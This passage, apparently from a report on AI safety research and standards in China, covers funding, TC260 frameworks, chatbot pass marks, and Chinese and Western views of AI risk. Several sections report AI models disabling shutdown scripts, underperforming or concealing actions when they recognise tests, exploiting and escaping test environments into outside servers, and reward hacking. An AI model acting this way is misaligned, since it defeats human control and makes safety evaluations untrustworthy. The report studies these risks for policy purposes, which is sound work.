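Such laboratories can offer enough computing capacity to train a large model, which an ordinary grant often cannot. Shanghai AI Laboratory's four-stage training of a 72-billion-parameter model would be difficult for a professor with a general grant and a few graphics processors. Verification needs much less computing. Ren and colleagues' certificate checks took hours at most, so a university group can compete in that field without a city's backing.

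### Companies and their customers

Company support for academic work is easiest to see in author lists. Researchers from WeChat AI worked with Peking University on hidden triggers that make agents misbehave. RealAI, a safety company, worked with a Tsinghua group on images that mislead chatbots, and SenseTime employees helped ShanghaiTech University develop the RePO method. The author lists show that companies contributed staff time, but not whether they also paid the universities.

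CAICT has evaluated AI products since 2018, and *Chinese AISI Counterparts* suggests that developers submit models partly because a good score helps them win customers. This brings attention, and possibly money, to the tests that buyers care about. A bank choosing a chatbot will want to know whether it insults people or leaks personal data. The bank has less reason to fund research into whether a future model would resist being switched off, because it would bear the cost while everyone shared the benefits.

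### Independent groups

Nick Corvino argued in an October 2026 essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk that independent safety researchers in China have "basically no money", and blamed limited philanthropy and a shortage of established full-time jobs. Corvino also argued that the funding system and the rules for non-profits favour work inside established institutions, and that companies that provide safety services depend on finding customers. Corvino studied at Peking University's Yenching Academy and is now a visiting researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, according to its profile page *Nick Corvino*.

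The state grant system supports part of this argument. The NSFC pays its grants through registered host institutions, mostly universities and research institutes, so someone who leaves a university to start a small safety group needs a host to take on the project. The community run by CMLKevin and Sun is in a similar position and is still seeking money for its plan to audit training environments.

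EconoTimes explains that under China's law on overseas non-governmental organisations, a foreign charity may not carry out or finance activities in China unless it registers an office there or finds a Chinese partner and files the project as a temporary activity. If it works through a partner, the money has to pass through the partner's bank account, with separate accounts for the project. A university can handle this paperwork, but researchers without an institution may struggle to find a partner.

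Chinese philanthropy is large enough to help fund this field, but there is little evidence of how much reaches it. Tsinghua University's Institute for Philanthropy and the research group Yishan Data estimated that 9.65% of donations to Chinese social organisations and Red Cross bodies in 2023 went to scientific research. The estimate covers all sciences and does not show how much went to AI safety. Companies gave more than three quarters of the total, so a safety group that relied on donations might have to seek money from firms whose products it wants to test.

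Corvino's claim is plausible for small groups outside established institutions, but not for Chinese safety research as a whole, since 20 university groups and several state laboratories evidently have the means to publish. "Independent" can also mean independent of the developers, and a university team paid by the NSFC is independent in that sense. Its members can criticise DeepSeek without risking their salaries, though they might be more careful about criticising a ministry. Fangcun AI's tests of DeepSeek's model show that some independent testing gets support.

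It is not known how scarce the money is. EconoTimes notes that the paper counts and donation figures do not show how much independent groups receive, and that the paper counts do not measure full-time jobs outside established institutions. There appears to be no published total for state spending on AI safety, and no breakdown into alignment, verification and content control. Paper counts cannot substitute for these figures, because a proof by one mathematician and a training run on hundreds of processors each count as one paper.

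Chinese experts were already discussing minimum funding levels for AI safety research in early 2024, according to *The State of AI Safety in China*. To enforce such a minimum, officials would have to decide whether proofs of safe braking, content filters and tests for loss of control all count as AI safety research.

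## Standards bodies and what they require

Chinese standards committees turn words such as *anquan* and *kexin* into lists of risks, test questions and pass marks. Setting a minimum budget for safety research would require some of the same choices. Many documents would apply to a company that trains a delivery robot with reinforcement learning, but few are binding and hardly any deal with how the robot learns.

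### When a standard is binding

China's Standardisation Law distinguishes several kinds of standard. The table adds practice guides, which are not formally standards.

| Document | Who issues it | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory national standard (GB) | Central government | Nobody may sell a product or service that falls short |
| Recommended national standard (GB/T) | National standards authorities | Voluntary, unless a law, a contract or a company's own declaration makes it binding |
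| Industry standard | A ministry | Voluntary on the same terms |
| Association standard | An industry body | Binding on those who agree to follow it |
| Practice guide | A committee's secretariat | Advice |

The law reserves mandatory standards for matters such as health, the safety of people and property, and national security. One of them, GB 45438, has specified since September 2025 how companies must label AI-generated text, images, audio and video.

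A recommended national standard starts as a proposal to a technical committee. If the national standards administration approves the project, companies, institutes and agencies write a draft, which goes out for public comment and then to expert review before publication. The whole process often takes years. The secretariat of TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, can issue a practice guide much faster. In early 2026 OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model operate a computer, spread quickly through China. The industry ministry's vulnerability database issued a warning on 5 February, and by April TC260 had drafted a guide to installing, using and removing the program, according to *AI Safety in China #26*.

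Companies help write the guidance meant for them. Huawei, Xiaomi, Alibaba Cloud and two large state banks are among the drafters of TC260's *人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026), a draft guide to the security of AI applications. Their engineers know what is practical, but they can also object to an expensive requirement before anyone outside has read it.

### Who writes what

TC260's AI documents cover attacks, data leaks and illegal content in the most detail. Another committee, SAC/TC28/SC42, is the Chinese counterpart of the ISO/IEC group that writes international AI standards. The China Electronics Standardization Institute runs the Chinese committee's secretariat.

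The industry ministry set up its own AI standards committee at the end of 2024. The committee writes industry standards on subjects including data sets, large models and AI risks, and CAICT runs its secretariat. CAICT also reaches companies through the AI Industry Alliance (AIIA). In February 2026, the alliance led an effort in which 13 Chinese companies signed safety commitments on agents.

An industry body can bring users and security companies together to write an association standard, which may later become an industry or national standard, according to Tang Ning of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance, quoted in CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026).

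### The 2023 standard for algorithms

TC260's GB/T 42888, published in August 2023, is a recommended standard for assessing the security of machine-learning algorithms and the services built on them. Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning, so the developer of a robot trained this way could use the standard. Engineers might test whether a sticker on a rubbish bin makes the robot mistake the bin for open road, or whether an outsider could alter its policy's weights.

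The standard is general and does not specify how often a machine may endanger a pedestrian. The developer has to choose the cost limit, so a company that allows one pavement crossing in ten trips could follow the same procedure as one that allows none. The standard also provides for an assessment, which is weaker than a proof that the robot will never enter an unsafe state.

### The rules for chatbots

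The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, which the Cyberspace Administration and six other bodies issued in July 2023, are binding. They apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. They exempt research and development that has not led to a public service. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must carry out a safety assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities.

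These rules cover generated content, so they do not apply to a delivery robot's steering and braking. A collision would instead fall under traffic and product law. If the robot also chats with passers-by through a language model, the rules may apply to the chat, and a rude remark could break a binding rule on AI.

A provider that discovers illegal output must stop it, correct the model by means such as further training, and report the case. The measures don't specify the kind of training, so either Safe RLHF or training the model to imitate better answers would meet the requirement.

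TC260's recommended standard GB/T 45654, in force since November 2025, sets out how a provider can show that a model is safe enough. It grew out of the October 2023 draft that listed violations of "socialist core values" among its harms, and out of a technical document that TC260 published in February 2024. The 2024 document divides 31 risks into five groups. Besides violations of those values, they cover discrimination, commercial misconduct, infringement of people's rights, and answers too unreliable for sensitive uses such as medicine. It also has numerical pass marks:

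- At least 90% of the model's answers to a random sample of 1,000 or more test questions must be acceptable.
- The model must refuse at least 95% of the sampled questions that it ought to refuse.
- It must refuse no more than 5% of the sampled questions that it ought to answer.

The first of these is a limit on average cost, although the document does not use the term. If an unacceptable answer has a cost of 1 and any other answer a cost of 0, the condition is

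E[ c ] ≤ 0.1

This is the type of limit under which the delivery robot could cut across the pavement on one trip in ten, and it has the same weakness. A model can give 100 bad answers in 1,000 and still pass, even if all of them concern the same danger. The test does measure the overall rate of acceptable answers fairly precisely. A model whose true rate is 88% would reach 90% in a sample of 1,000 only about 3% of the time. The third pass mark stops a provider from meeting the other two with a model that refuses everything.

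The 2024 document has one relevant requirement for training, which is that the safety of generated content must be among the main criteria for judging results. A developer can meet it equally well with a Lagrange multiplier or with a fixed weight for safety in the reward, as Shanghai AI Laboratory used for SafeWork-R1.

GB/T 45654 is formally voluntary, but providers must pass a safety assessment before they can register a public chatbot. The standard's pass marks were written for that assessment, so companies have good reason to meet them.

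### The first two frameworks

TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework covers far more than chatbots but has less legal force. According to DataGuidance's *China*, the 2024 version is not a national standard or a mandatory law or regulation.

The 2024 version sorts risks into those inherent in the technology and those that arise in its use. DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024) points out that the framework classifies risks by type and not by severity, whereas the European Union's AI Act puts AI systems into four risk levels with different duties for each. The Chinese framework does propose testing systems by risk level in future, and registering those that pass a threshold of computing and reasoning capacity or are used in certain industries.

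Some of TC260's technical measures would suit the delivery robot well. TC260 recommends that developers remove functions open to abuse and limit a system to a preset range of services, so a parcel robot should not carry passengers. It also recommends efficient emergency controls for systems in areas that directly affect public safety. For a robot, this could mean a remote stop button. The principles, risks and technical measures do not mention reinforcement learning, cost limits or formal proof.

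The second version, from 2025, added the grading that DLA Piper had found missing. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* identifies this and a finer classification of risks as the main changes. Jiang (2025), in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, describes a move from a fixed list of risks to a method for managing AI throughout its life cycle. The second version also introduced a third class of risk, for effects on society such as job losses, and a set of basic principles for trustworthy AI.

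### Framework 3.0

TC260 released the third version of the AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the drafters included the Cyberspace Research Institute of China and the Cyberspace Administration's data and technology centre, along with research institutes and companies.

The framework starts with five principles. The first combines tolerance for innovation with a safety floor. Under it, TC260 recommends regulatory *sandboxes*, supervised trials with some room for error. For a delivery robot, a sandbox could be a few streets where the city permits tests. These sandboxes are unrelated to the virtual computers in which DeepSeek trains its agents. In the 2024 text of this principle, TC260 promised timely action against threats to national security, the public interest and individual rights. It has now made a small but important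 addition, threats to human survival and development.

The second principle is to match precautions to risk. Developers and regulators should grade an application by its setting, its level of intelligence and its scale. A single robot in a fenced warehouse would therefore need fewer precautions than ten thousand robots on public pavements, even if they all ran the same policy.

The third principle combines technical measures with management and divides responsibility among developers, service providers and users. The fourth concerns international cooperation. The fifth pairs trustworthy use with preventing loss of control and lists agents that escape control as a prominent risk.

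There are three classes of risk:

- *Inherent risks* come from flaws in models, algorithms, data and computing equipment. Examples are invented facts, biased training data and insufficient alignment during training.
- *Application risks* arise when people misuse a system or it fails in use. This class covers agents, robots and cyberattacks.
- *Derivative risks* are the wider effects on society, the environment, culture and ethics, up to AI that escapes human control. The English table of contents also calls them "secondary" risks.

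Several of the inherent risks are familiar to researchers on cost-limited training. TC260 warns of incomplete labelling rules and incompetent annotators, either of which would distort a cost model. It also points out that users of open models can remove or weaken the safety mechanisms, and that the developer cannot repair every copy. The Peking University group studied this situation in its experiments on undoing safety training. TC260 criticises closed models because outsiders find it hard to inspect a safety mechanism that the company alone has designed.

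### Models that refuse to shut down

The 2024 framework treated loss of control as a possibility for the future, in which AI might copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize power. The 2026 version describes behaviour that developers have already seen. In a box on unexpected autonomous behaviour, TC260 cites industry reports of three kinds of case:

- Some models continued with a task after an order to shut down, by changing or disabling the shutdown script.
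- Some models recognised a test and then performed below their ability or concealed what they had done, in order to get a better assessment.
- Some models exploited flaws in a test environment to raise their scores, broke out of it and entered real systems outside.

TC260 warns that such behaviour may defeat safety limits, bypass human intervention and make safety tests less valid. It lists the behaviour as an inherent risk of models, alongside invented facts, rather than as a distant effect on society. TC260 therefore treats resistance to shutdown as a defect that developers should look for and fix.

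A major state-affiliated think tank had been less worried about loss of control, ranking it a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term, according to an earlier issue of the newsletter AI Safety in China.

Researchers on reinforcement learning would call the third kind of case reward hacking. TC260 observes that models break rules to complete a task, but does not trace this to training by reward. The connection would be useful to a robot company. If an operator permanently stops a delivery robot, the robot loses the reward for delivering its parcel, so a policy that could block the stop signal would earn more. The designer can require the policy to obey the signal and also build the robot so that the policy cannot interfere with it.

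### Agents and robots in the framework

The 2026 version lists the risks of agents and of *embodied* AI, meaning robots and other machines with a body, under separate headings. Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, says in an interview in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that what an agent does in virtual space now affects the physical world.

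A delivery robot could fall under both headings. A government policy document translated by Sinocism defines agents as systems that can perceive, remember, decide, interact and act autonomously, and a robot that learns its routes does all of this.

Four of the risks concern agents: misuse of identity and permissions, faulty planning, hijacked or poisoned tools, and corrupted memory. For instance, an attacker might give the delivery robot a false map that shows a staircase as a ramp.

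The four risks for robots are closer to the work on safe reinforcement learning:

- *Perception.* Glare, an obstacle or a deliberate attack may mislead the sensors.
- *Physical action.* A wrong decision, a faulty control algorithm or broken hardware may injure someone.
- *Contact with people.* A robot may come too close or encourage emotional dependence, and after an accident it may be unclear who is responsible.
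- *Groups.* One faulty machine may disrupt a whole fleet in a warehouse or on the road.

A learned policy that cuts across a busy pavement would count as a faulty control algorithm. TC260 identifies this danger but gives no permitted probability of injury and no method for calculating one. It does not mention reinforcement learning, cost limits or formal proof in its principles, its descriptions of model, agent and robot risks, or its section and annex titles.

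The later sections contain technical measures, measures for government and industry, and guidelines for four groups: those who develop models, build applications, run them and use them. A robot company might belong to the first three groups, and its customers to the fourth. The first of three annexes covers the grading of risks. The second, by far the longest at nine pages in the Chinese text, is a framework for managing the risks of agents. The third sets out the basic principles for trustworthy AI in two pages. That seems unlikely to be enough to define *kexin* precisely enough for engineers to verify it, as the 2007 software programme tried to do.

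CNR says the framework expects companies to build safety into a product's design, development, launch, operation and retirement. Li Yangchun of the Cyberspace Research Institute describes three layers of checking, in which the company assesses itself, a third party verifies the result, and regulators carry out reviews and spot checks. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the Cyberspace Administration's data and technology centre, concedes that China still lacks regular professional tests for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails.

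The framework is still guidance, so a robot maker that ignored it would not in itself be breaking the law, but might find this awkward to explain after an accident. In 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen calls the framework a ruler regulators can use to measure companies, and suggests that companies that follow it will win more customer trust.

### The working group on AI safety

WG9, TC260's AI safety working group under Zhou Bowen, is now mainly responsible for turning such guidance into standards. Before March 2026, a group for emerging technologies, which also dealt with quantum computing, did most of this work. WG9's vice-chairs come from CAICT (Wei Kai), the national cyber emergency team, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and the state's centre for evaluating information security. This leadership has a lot of experience with attacks and crime but relatively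 little with machines that move. Concordia AI has also joined the group.

At the first meeting, Zhou called for work on frontier risks before they materialise and for closer international cooperation. The priorities TC260 published a few days later were more practical, according to *AI Safety in China #26*: risk grading for AI applications, a way to assess companies' safety capabilities, human-like chat services, agents, guardrails, and data protection. The grading standard would probably matter most to a robot company, since it could determine how much testing a robot needs.

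WG9 also has to propose a system of AI safety standards. TC260 published a first plan in January 2025 to put the original framework into practice, but by spring 2026 it had not updated the plan for the framework's second version. With a new framework every September, the standards are likely to lag further behind.

TC260's most detailed work on agents before Framework 3.0 was a 90-page report. According to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, the report identifies 11 threats to an agent's perception, planning, memory and actions, and pairs them with countermeasures. Most of the threats are everyday problems such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools. But the countermeasures include limits on an agent's range of behaviour and autonomy, and mechanisms that let people intervene.

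TC260's limits on behaviour are its closest equivalent to the constraints in safe reinforcement learning. A company could enforce them by adding a safety filter outside the model, by training the model under a cost limit, or by doing both. The report proposes eight new standards, six of them for the next one or two years. The first on the list is a general security framework for agents. A standard on testing agents would be the natural place to set a numerical limit, such as the maximum acceptable share of runs in which an agent disables its shutdown software.

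### Ethics reviews and emergencies

On 2 April 2026, the industry ministry and nine other bodies issued binding measures on ethics reviews. Universities, research institutes and companies must set up committees to review AI projects before they go ahead, or send the work to an outside centre. Certain high-risk projects need a second review by experts. A university team might have to explain to a committee why its robot will learn on a real street rather than in a simulator. The measures come closer to addressing safety during training than anything in the chatbot rules. However, a committee without a control engineer may not know which guarantee to ask for.

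TC260's May 2026 guideline on the ethics and safety of AI applications is for reference only. It covers personal information, automated decisions, content labels, algorithms and intellectual property, according to SESEC's *Translation of Official Interpretation of TC260-005* (2026). The robot's developer would have to consider the faces its camera records.

According to AI Safety in China, TC260's September 2025 practice guide on AI emergencies covers harmful content, data incidents and cyberattacks, with four levels of severity. Under the guide, a company should prepare a response team, monitor its system, contain incidents, notify regulators of significant ones, and review what went wrong. The guide applies if a robot hits someone because an attacker altered its policy, but the same accident caused by a badly designed reward fits none of the three types. The guide also omits loss of control.

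### Official tests

CAICT runs the best-known official tests. Its 2024 AI Safety Benchmark originally covered harmful content, resistance to attacks and safety in applications. The second version, from February 2026, added agents, specific settings such as energy, finance and transport, and frontier risks such as deception and loss of control. The test categories announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the benchmark. The first results of the year were for agents that run on users' own devices. These agents rarely produced harmful content, but many had trouble refusing unsafe or malicious tasks.

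Participation in CAICT's safety evaluations is voluntary. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, companies register, CAICT tests their products in June and July, and then it issues certificates and publishes results. Most of the published results do not identify the model. In July 2025, CAICT assessed the security of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu and rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable". An anonymous high-risk rating may persuade the developer to fix the model, but customers cannot tell which model to avoid.

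According to the legal scholar Zhang Linghan, whose views ChinAI summarises, Chinese rules for frontier AI do not require regular *red-teaming*, in which testers try to make a system fail. They rely mainly on researchers' ethics and on timely reports to the government.

In July 2026, a research centre under the industry ministry began recruiting companies and experts for another benchmark. It will cover content, values, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness, according to Chen (2026), *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*. It will partly use *fuzzing*, in which a program feeds a system large numbers of unusual inputs to find ones that make it fail. The benchmark will include 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in TC260's document for chatbots, so it may be a more thorough test of the same list.

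The tests that ChinAI describes are for coding models, development platforms, smartphones and software agents. None of them would measure whether a delivery robot stops in time, though CAICT's transport category could one day include such a test.

### Two international documents

The international committee on AI has dealt with proof and machine safety more directly. Its 2023 standard, ISO/IEC 24029-2, covers the use of formal methods to assess a neural network's robustness. It distinguishes several kinds of property, including *stability*, which means that the network's output changes only by an acceptable amount when the input changes within set bounds. An engineer might try to prove that the robot still brakes for a pedestrian if every pixel becomes up to 5% darker. *Reachability* covers proofs about a network that controls something over several steps, such as the robot on the raised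 path.

East China Normal University's tools could supply such evidence for small controllers, but the standard does not make it easier to produce for large ones. Robustness is also a narrower property than safety, because a policy can behave the same way in any light and still drive a robot onto the pavement.

ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) applies *functional safety*, the engineering discipline behind emergency brakes and industrial cut-off switches, to whole systems that contain AI. It discusses AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from equipment controlled by AI, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. As a technical report, it offers guidance and contains no requirements.

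For the delivery robot, engineers following ISO/IEC 24029-2 would try to prove a property of the network that steers it. With TR 5469 as a guide, they could leave the network unproven and add a simple brake, triggered by a distance sensor, that the network cannot override. This is the same idea as a safety filter. Only this second approach is practical today for a vision-language-action model, but it cannot prevent accidents that braking would not avoid.

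Neither document covers rewards or cost limits, and neither binds a company in China unless a Chinese rule, standard or contract refers to it. But China has adopted the main international standard on functional safety, IEC 61508, as the recommended standard GB/T 20438. At the second of its four safety levels, a safety function that works continuously must fail dangerously less than once in a million hours on average. Showing this by testing alone, with 95% confidence, would take about three million hours without such a failure, or roughly four months of nonstop driving by a thousand robots.

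GB/T 20438 also lists formal proof among its techniques for checking software. None of TC260's frameworks lists it in its account of risks. But GB/T 20438 was written for conventional programs, and above the lowest safety integrity level it advises against using AI to correct faults.

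## Chinese and Western accounts of AI safety compared

Engineers in Germany and China can design an emergency brake to the same functional-safety standard, IEC 61508. There is no similarly agreed text on what makes an AI system safe, and people disagree about it within each country as well as between countries. Western writers on AI safety include lawyers who specialise in dangerous products, researchers on discrimination, and people who fear that AI could end human life. Chinese writers on the subject include a spy chief, Party theorists, and university researchers who publish with colleagues abroad.

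### What counts as harm

Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, listed six AI risks in the Cyberspace Administration's journal on 13 September 2026, beginning with threats to political security, according to Martin (2026) in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*. He wrote of "hostile forces" that use AI to produce political rumours cheaply and in bulk. Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, adds that Chen feared a convincing fake of a senior leader could set off unrest. Chen also named two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, as dangers to Chinese infrastructure, but did not say that anyone had used them against China.

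CAICT had ranked the risks differently ten months earlier, in a November 2025 report that weighs each risk's severity and likelihood and the maturity of the technology. According to AI Safety in China, the report gave medium priority to data leaks from chatbots in some industries, because they are likely but not very severe. It gave medium to low priority to loss of control over human-level AI, because this seemed unlikely soon, though it would be very severe. CAICT still recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

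Many Western researchers on catastrophic risk would reverse CAICT's ranking. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) defines its subject as preventing AI from posing risks at least comparable to human extinction in moral significance. Harm on that scale can outweigh a smaller harm that is much more likely. For example, a data leak that does one unit of harm and has an even chance of happening this year has an expected harm of 0.5. A loss of control that does a million units of harm has an expected harm of 10, even if its probability is only one in 100,000. However, CAICT was ranking measures for regulators, who can order a company to close a leak today, whereas nobody knows which order would prevent a loss of control ten years from now.

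CAICT's position has parallels in the West. Some researchers on fairness argue that talk of extinction distracts from systems that already misidentify suspects or unfairly reject loan applicants. The European Union's AI Act borrows many of its mechanisms from product-safety law. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks the idea of an AI takeover comes largely from projecting human behaviour onto machines.

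University researchers in China have a broader list than either Chen or CAICT. In *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey led from Peking University, Jiaming Ji, Tianyi Qiu and colleagues name four goals:

- *Robustness.* The system works reliably in unfamiliar or hostile conditions. A delivery robot still brakes in snow.
- *Interpretability.* People can understand how it reaches its decisions.
- *Controllability.* People can direct it and intervene when necessary.
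- *Ethicality.* It respects the moral standards and values of human society.

The first three have no political content. The fourth does not specify which society's values count, and Ji's group had to make that choice for BeaverTails. Calling the survey Chinese is also a simplification, since several contributors worked at British or American universities and others at Concordia AI.

### What causes it

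Technical researchers in China and the West give much the same causes of unsafe behaviour. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues in the United States, describes a hypothetical cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because it can work faster that way, or covers up a mess instead of removing it, which is a form of reward hacking. Ji, Qiu and colleagues also treat reward hacking as central. They add *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system learns a goal that fits its training examples but differs from the one its designers meant. If every customer in training had a green door, a delivery robot might learn to take parcels to green doors.

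This explanation has reached the Chinese security establishment. Fang Binxing, an engineer widely known as the father of China's internet censorship system, spoke at a conference on large models on 20 November 2026. According to Guangming Online's *如何给智能体划边界？* (2026), he said that AI needs no consciousness to be dangerous, and that an agent will treat human intervention as an obstacle once its goal outweighs its constraints. He blamed reinforcement learning, arguing that pursuing the best result under a reward function weakens safety limits. He proposed four rules: AI may plan but not rewrite its final goal, improve itself but not approve its own evolution, use resources but not expand its hold on them in a self-reinforcing loop, and use tools but not widen its own permissions.

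Fang's diagnosis applies to a reward function with a fixed penalty, but reinforcement learning can also use a separate cost limit. Researchers at Peking University and Tsinghua had published such methods four years before Fang's speech.

Party writers add a political cause. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models, which broke out of their test environment, reached the internet and entered the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, apparently to look for material about the test. *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026), an article on the website of the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, compares the models to an exam candidate who climbs out of the room and searches the teacher's drawers. It accepts OpenAI's explanation that the models were too focused on a single goal, but also blames America's market-led policy for putting too little emphasis on safety.

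The technical half of this explanation is more convincing. American market policy did not produce Moonshot's Kimi K3, which bypassed a test environment at the British AI Security Institute in August, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

Other Party writers are less worried about AI. Yang Jianlei contributed to *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026) in *Hongqi Wengao*, a magazine from *Qiushi*'s publisher. Yang calls AI a new "production tool" without consciousness or moral responsibility, and attributes panic about machines replacing people to ignorance of the technology. Fang would agree that AI lacks consciousness, but not that this makes it harmless.

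### Who must answer for it

China's Supreme People's Court has given one of the more concrete answers on liability for harm caused by AI, in an opinion described by Yablonskaya (2026) in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*. Under the opinion, the provider of generative software is liable for harm only if it was at fault, and developers and providers owe more care as their systems become more autonomous. The standard is harsher for robots, so the maker of a delivery robot that injures a pedestrian is in a weaker legal position than a chatbot company whose model has given bad advice.

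Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences wants a law that lets the State Council suspend the development or use of AI systems that pose extreme risks, whereas courts deal with harm after it has happened. Zhou argues that a misaligned superintelligence could threaten human survival, but wants strict conditions on the power so that officials don't abuse it. Zhou also reports that Chinese lawyers disagree about whether the country needs a comprehensive AI law.

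Anthropic favours independent monitors inside AI companies. China has not proposed this, according to The Straits Times, but its standards allow developers to commission outside assessments. Joint guidelines from May 2026 also require developers of agents to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour, and leave the final decision to the user. If an agent makes 400 decisions overnight, however, the user may have little real control over any of them.

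The public's role in AI safety differs more between China and the West than the rules do. American critics of AI can sue companies, organise protests and campaign against politicians. Yaqiu Wang, in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (2026), attributes the lack of open opposition in China to "control, not consent". If Wang is right, this lack of opposition is poor evidence that people there are satisfied with the state's account of safety.

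### What would show that a system is safe

CAICT found that Chinese and foreign benchmarks use similar methods but differ mainly in focus, with foreign testers concentrating on frontier risks and malicious intentions, and Chinese testers on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values. For example, CAICT and the technology company Ant Group found that 6% of DeepSeek R1's reasoning processes involved sensitive categories. They called this a "new type of content security risk", according to ChinAI.

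Some of CAICT's other tests resemble Western ones. When it tested Chinese coding models, people without expert knowledge obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts. The models resisted requests to rewrite code maliciously only 53.7% of the time.

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI went further in July 2025 with their *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. In it, a *red line* marks a level of risk that nobody should accept, and a *yellow line* gives early warning. Below the yellow line, a developer may release a model while monitoring it. Between the lines, the model needs stronger safeguards and a restricted release. Beyond the red line, development or use has to stop. Leading Western companies also tie their safeguards to thresholds of dangerous capability.

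In the first tests under the framework, no model crossed a red line. Most models crossed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation, and some reasoning models crossed the one for self-replication or deception. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* notes that the laboratory ran tests with Inspect, software from the British institute.

Evaluation awareness limits what such results can show for both Chinese and American models. According to 观察者网's *OpenAI首席科学家拉响警报* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that no laboratory had solved the problems of monitoring and aligning advanced models.

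Other Western researchers and inspectors use more ordinary evidence. A fairness researcher compares error rates between groups of people, and a product inspector checks a robot's brakes and accident record. Either could approve a system that would fail a test for deception. Ji, Qiu and colleagues describe a cycle in which developers train a system, test and govern it, and use what they learn when they train it again. They do not expect any single test to show that a system is safe.

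### From national control to loss of control

In 2017, the State Council called for "safe, reliable, and controllable" AI. Chinese leaders used such phrases for years in contexts that pointed to national security and sovereign control of the technology, according to the Carnegie Endowment. The State Council was probably not referring to machines that resist their operators. Carnegie finds the first hint of concern about frontier AI in September 2021, in a set of ethical norms from the science ministry's expert committee.

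Some Chinese scientists discussed the prospect of far more advanced AI before the government did. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* recounts that Huang Tiejun, who now chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, was writing about it in 2015.

TC260 included an explicit loss-of-control scenario in its framework in 2024. A year later, it added the possibility of a sudden leap in AI's intelligence and a principle on preventing loss of control. Yet CAICT published its medium-to-low ranking two months after that, so Chinese institutions had not agreed on how urgent the problem was. In July 2026, Xi Jinping said that AI should "always remain under human control".

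In November 2026, *Qiushi* published the most striking official warning, that during an "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid improvement, AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), a follow-up on the journal's website, repeats the warning and finds signs that frontier models are already escaping human constraints.

jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports that the analyst Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest statement on existential risk in so authoritative a Chinese outlet. Some readers may take it as the journal's own view and not as a change of policy, and *Qiushi* did not call for slower development. Still, it is hard to imagine the journal printing such a passage in 2017.

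### The dispute over pacing

On the weekend of 12–13 September 2026, Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, called on AI companies to slow down frontier development. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI made similar appeals. Amodei wanted a "worldwide pacing of the frontier" that would need China's cooperation, according to The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026). Lim's *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* (2026) points out that Amodei also described AI development as a race between democratic and authoritarian regimes.

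Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) notes that Amodei had argued that a Chinese lead would endanger American security. Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, replied on the Monday that fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" served nobody's interest. The same day, TC260 published its third framework, which includes the warning about models that disable their shutdown scripts. On the Tuesday, Guo called for prompt safeguards to stop AI from getting out of control, according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026).

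These statements are compatible, because a government can fear loss of control and still reject a pause. If one country is six months ahead and both stop for a year, the leader is still six months ahead afterwards, and the other country has lost a year in which it might have caught up. The proposal was even less attractive because it came from someone who wanted China to stay behind. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia, quoted by The News International, says China regards AI as a "core sovereignty capability".

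Confidence in the state's power may also play a part. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) suggests that Beijing could respond to a rogue AI by shutting it down, cutting off the internet and detaining those responsible. That would work only if someone noticed in time and the state could reach every copy. The OpenAI models had already entered another company's servers, and anyone abroad can run a Chinese open-weight model.

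The dispute also divided the West, with Washington closer to Beijing than to Anthropic on the pace of AI development. President Trump called efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy" that would benefit only China, according to Lee, and neither government agreed to slow down when Trump and Xi met later that month.

*How China became climate-pilled* (Chan, 2026) gives a reason to think that Beijing's position could change. China came to take climate change seriously in the late 2000s, and Chan argues that AI safety, too, must look to Chinese policymakers like a domestic priority rather than a foreign demand. The comparison is limited because solar panels and electric cars gave China new export industries, which a pause in AI development would not do.

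### Is Chinese "safety" mainly content control?

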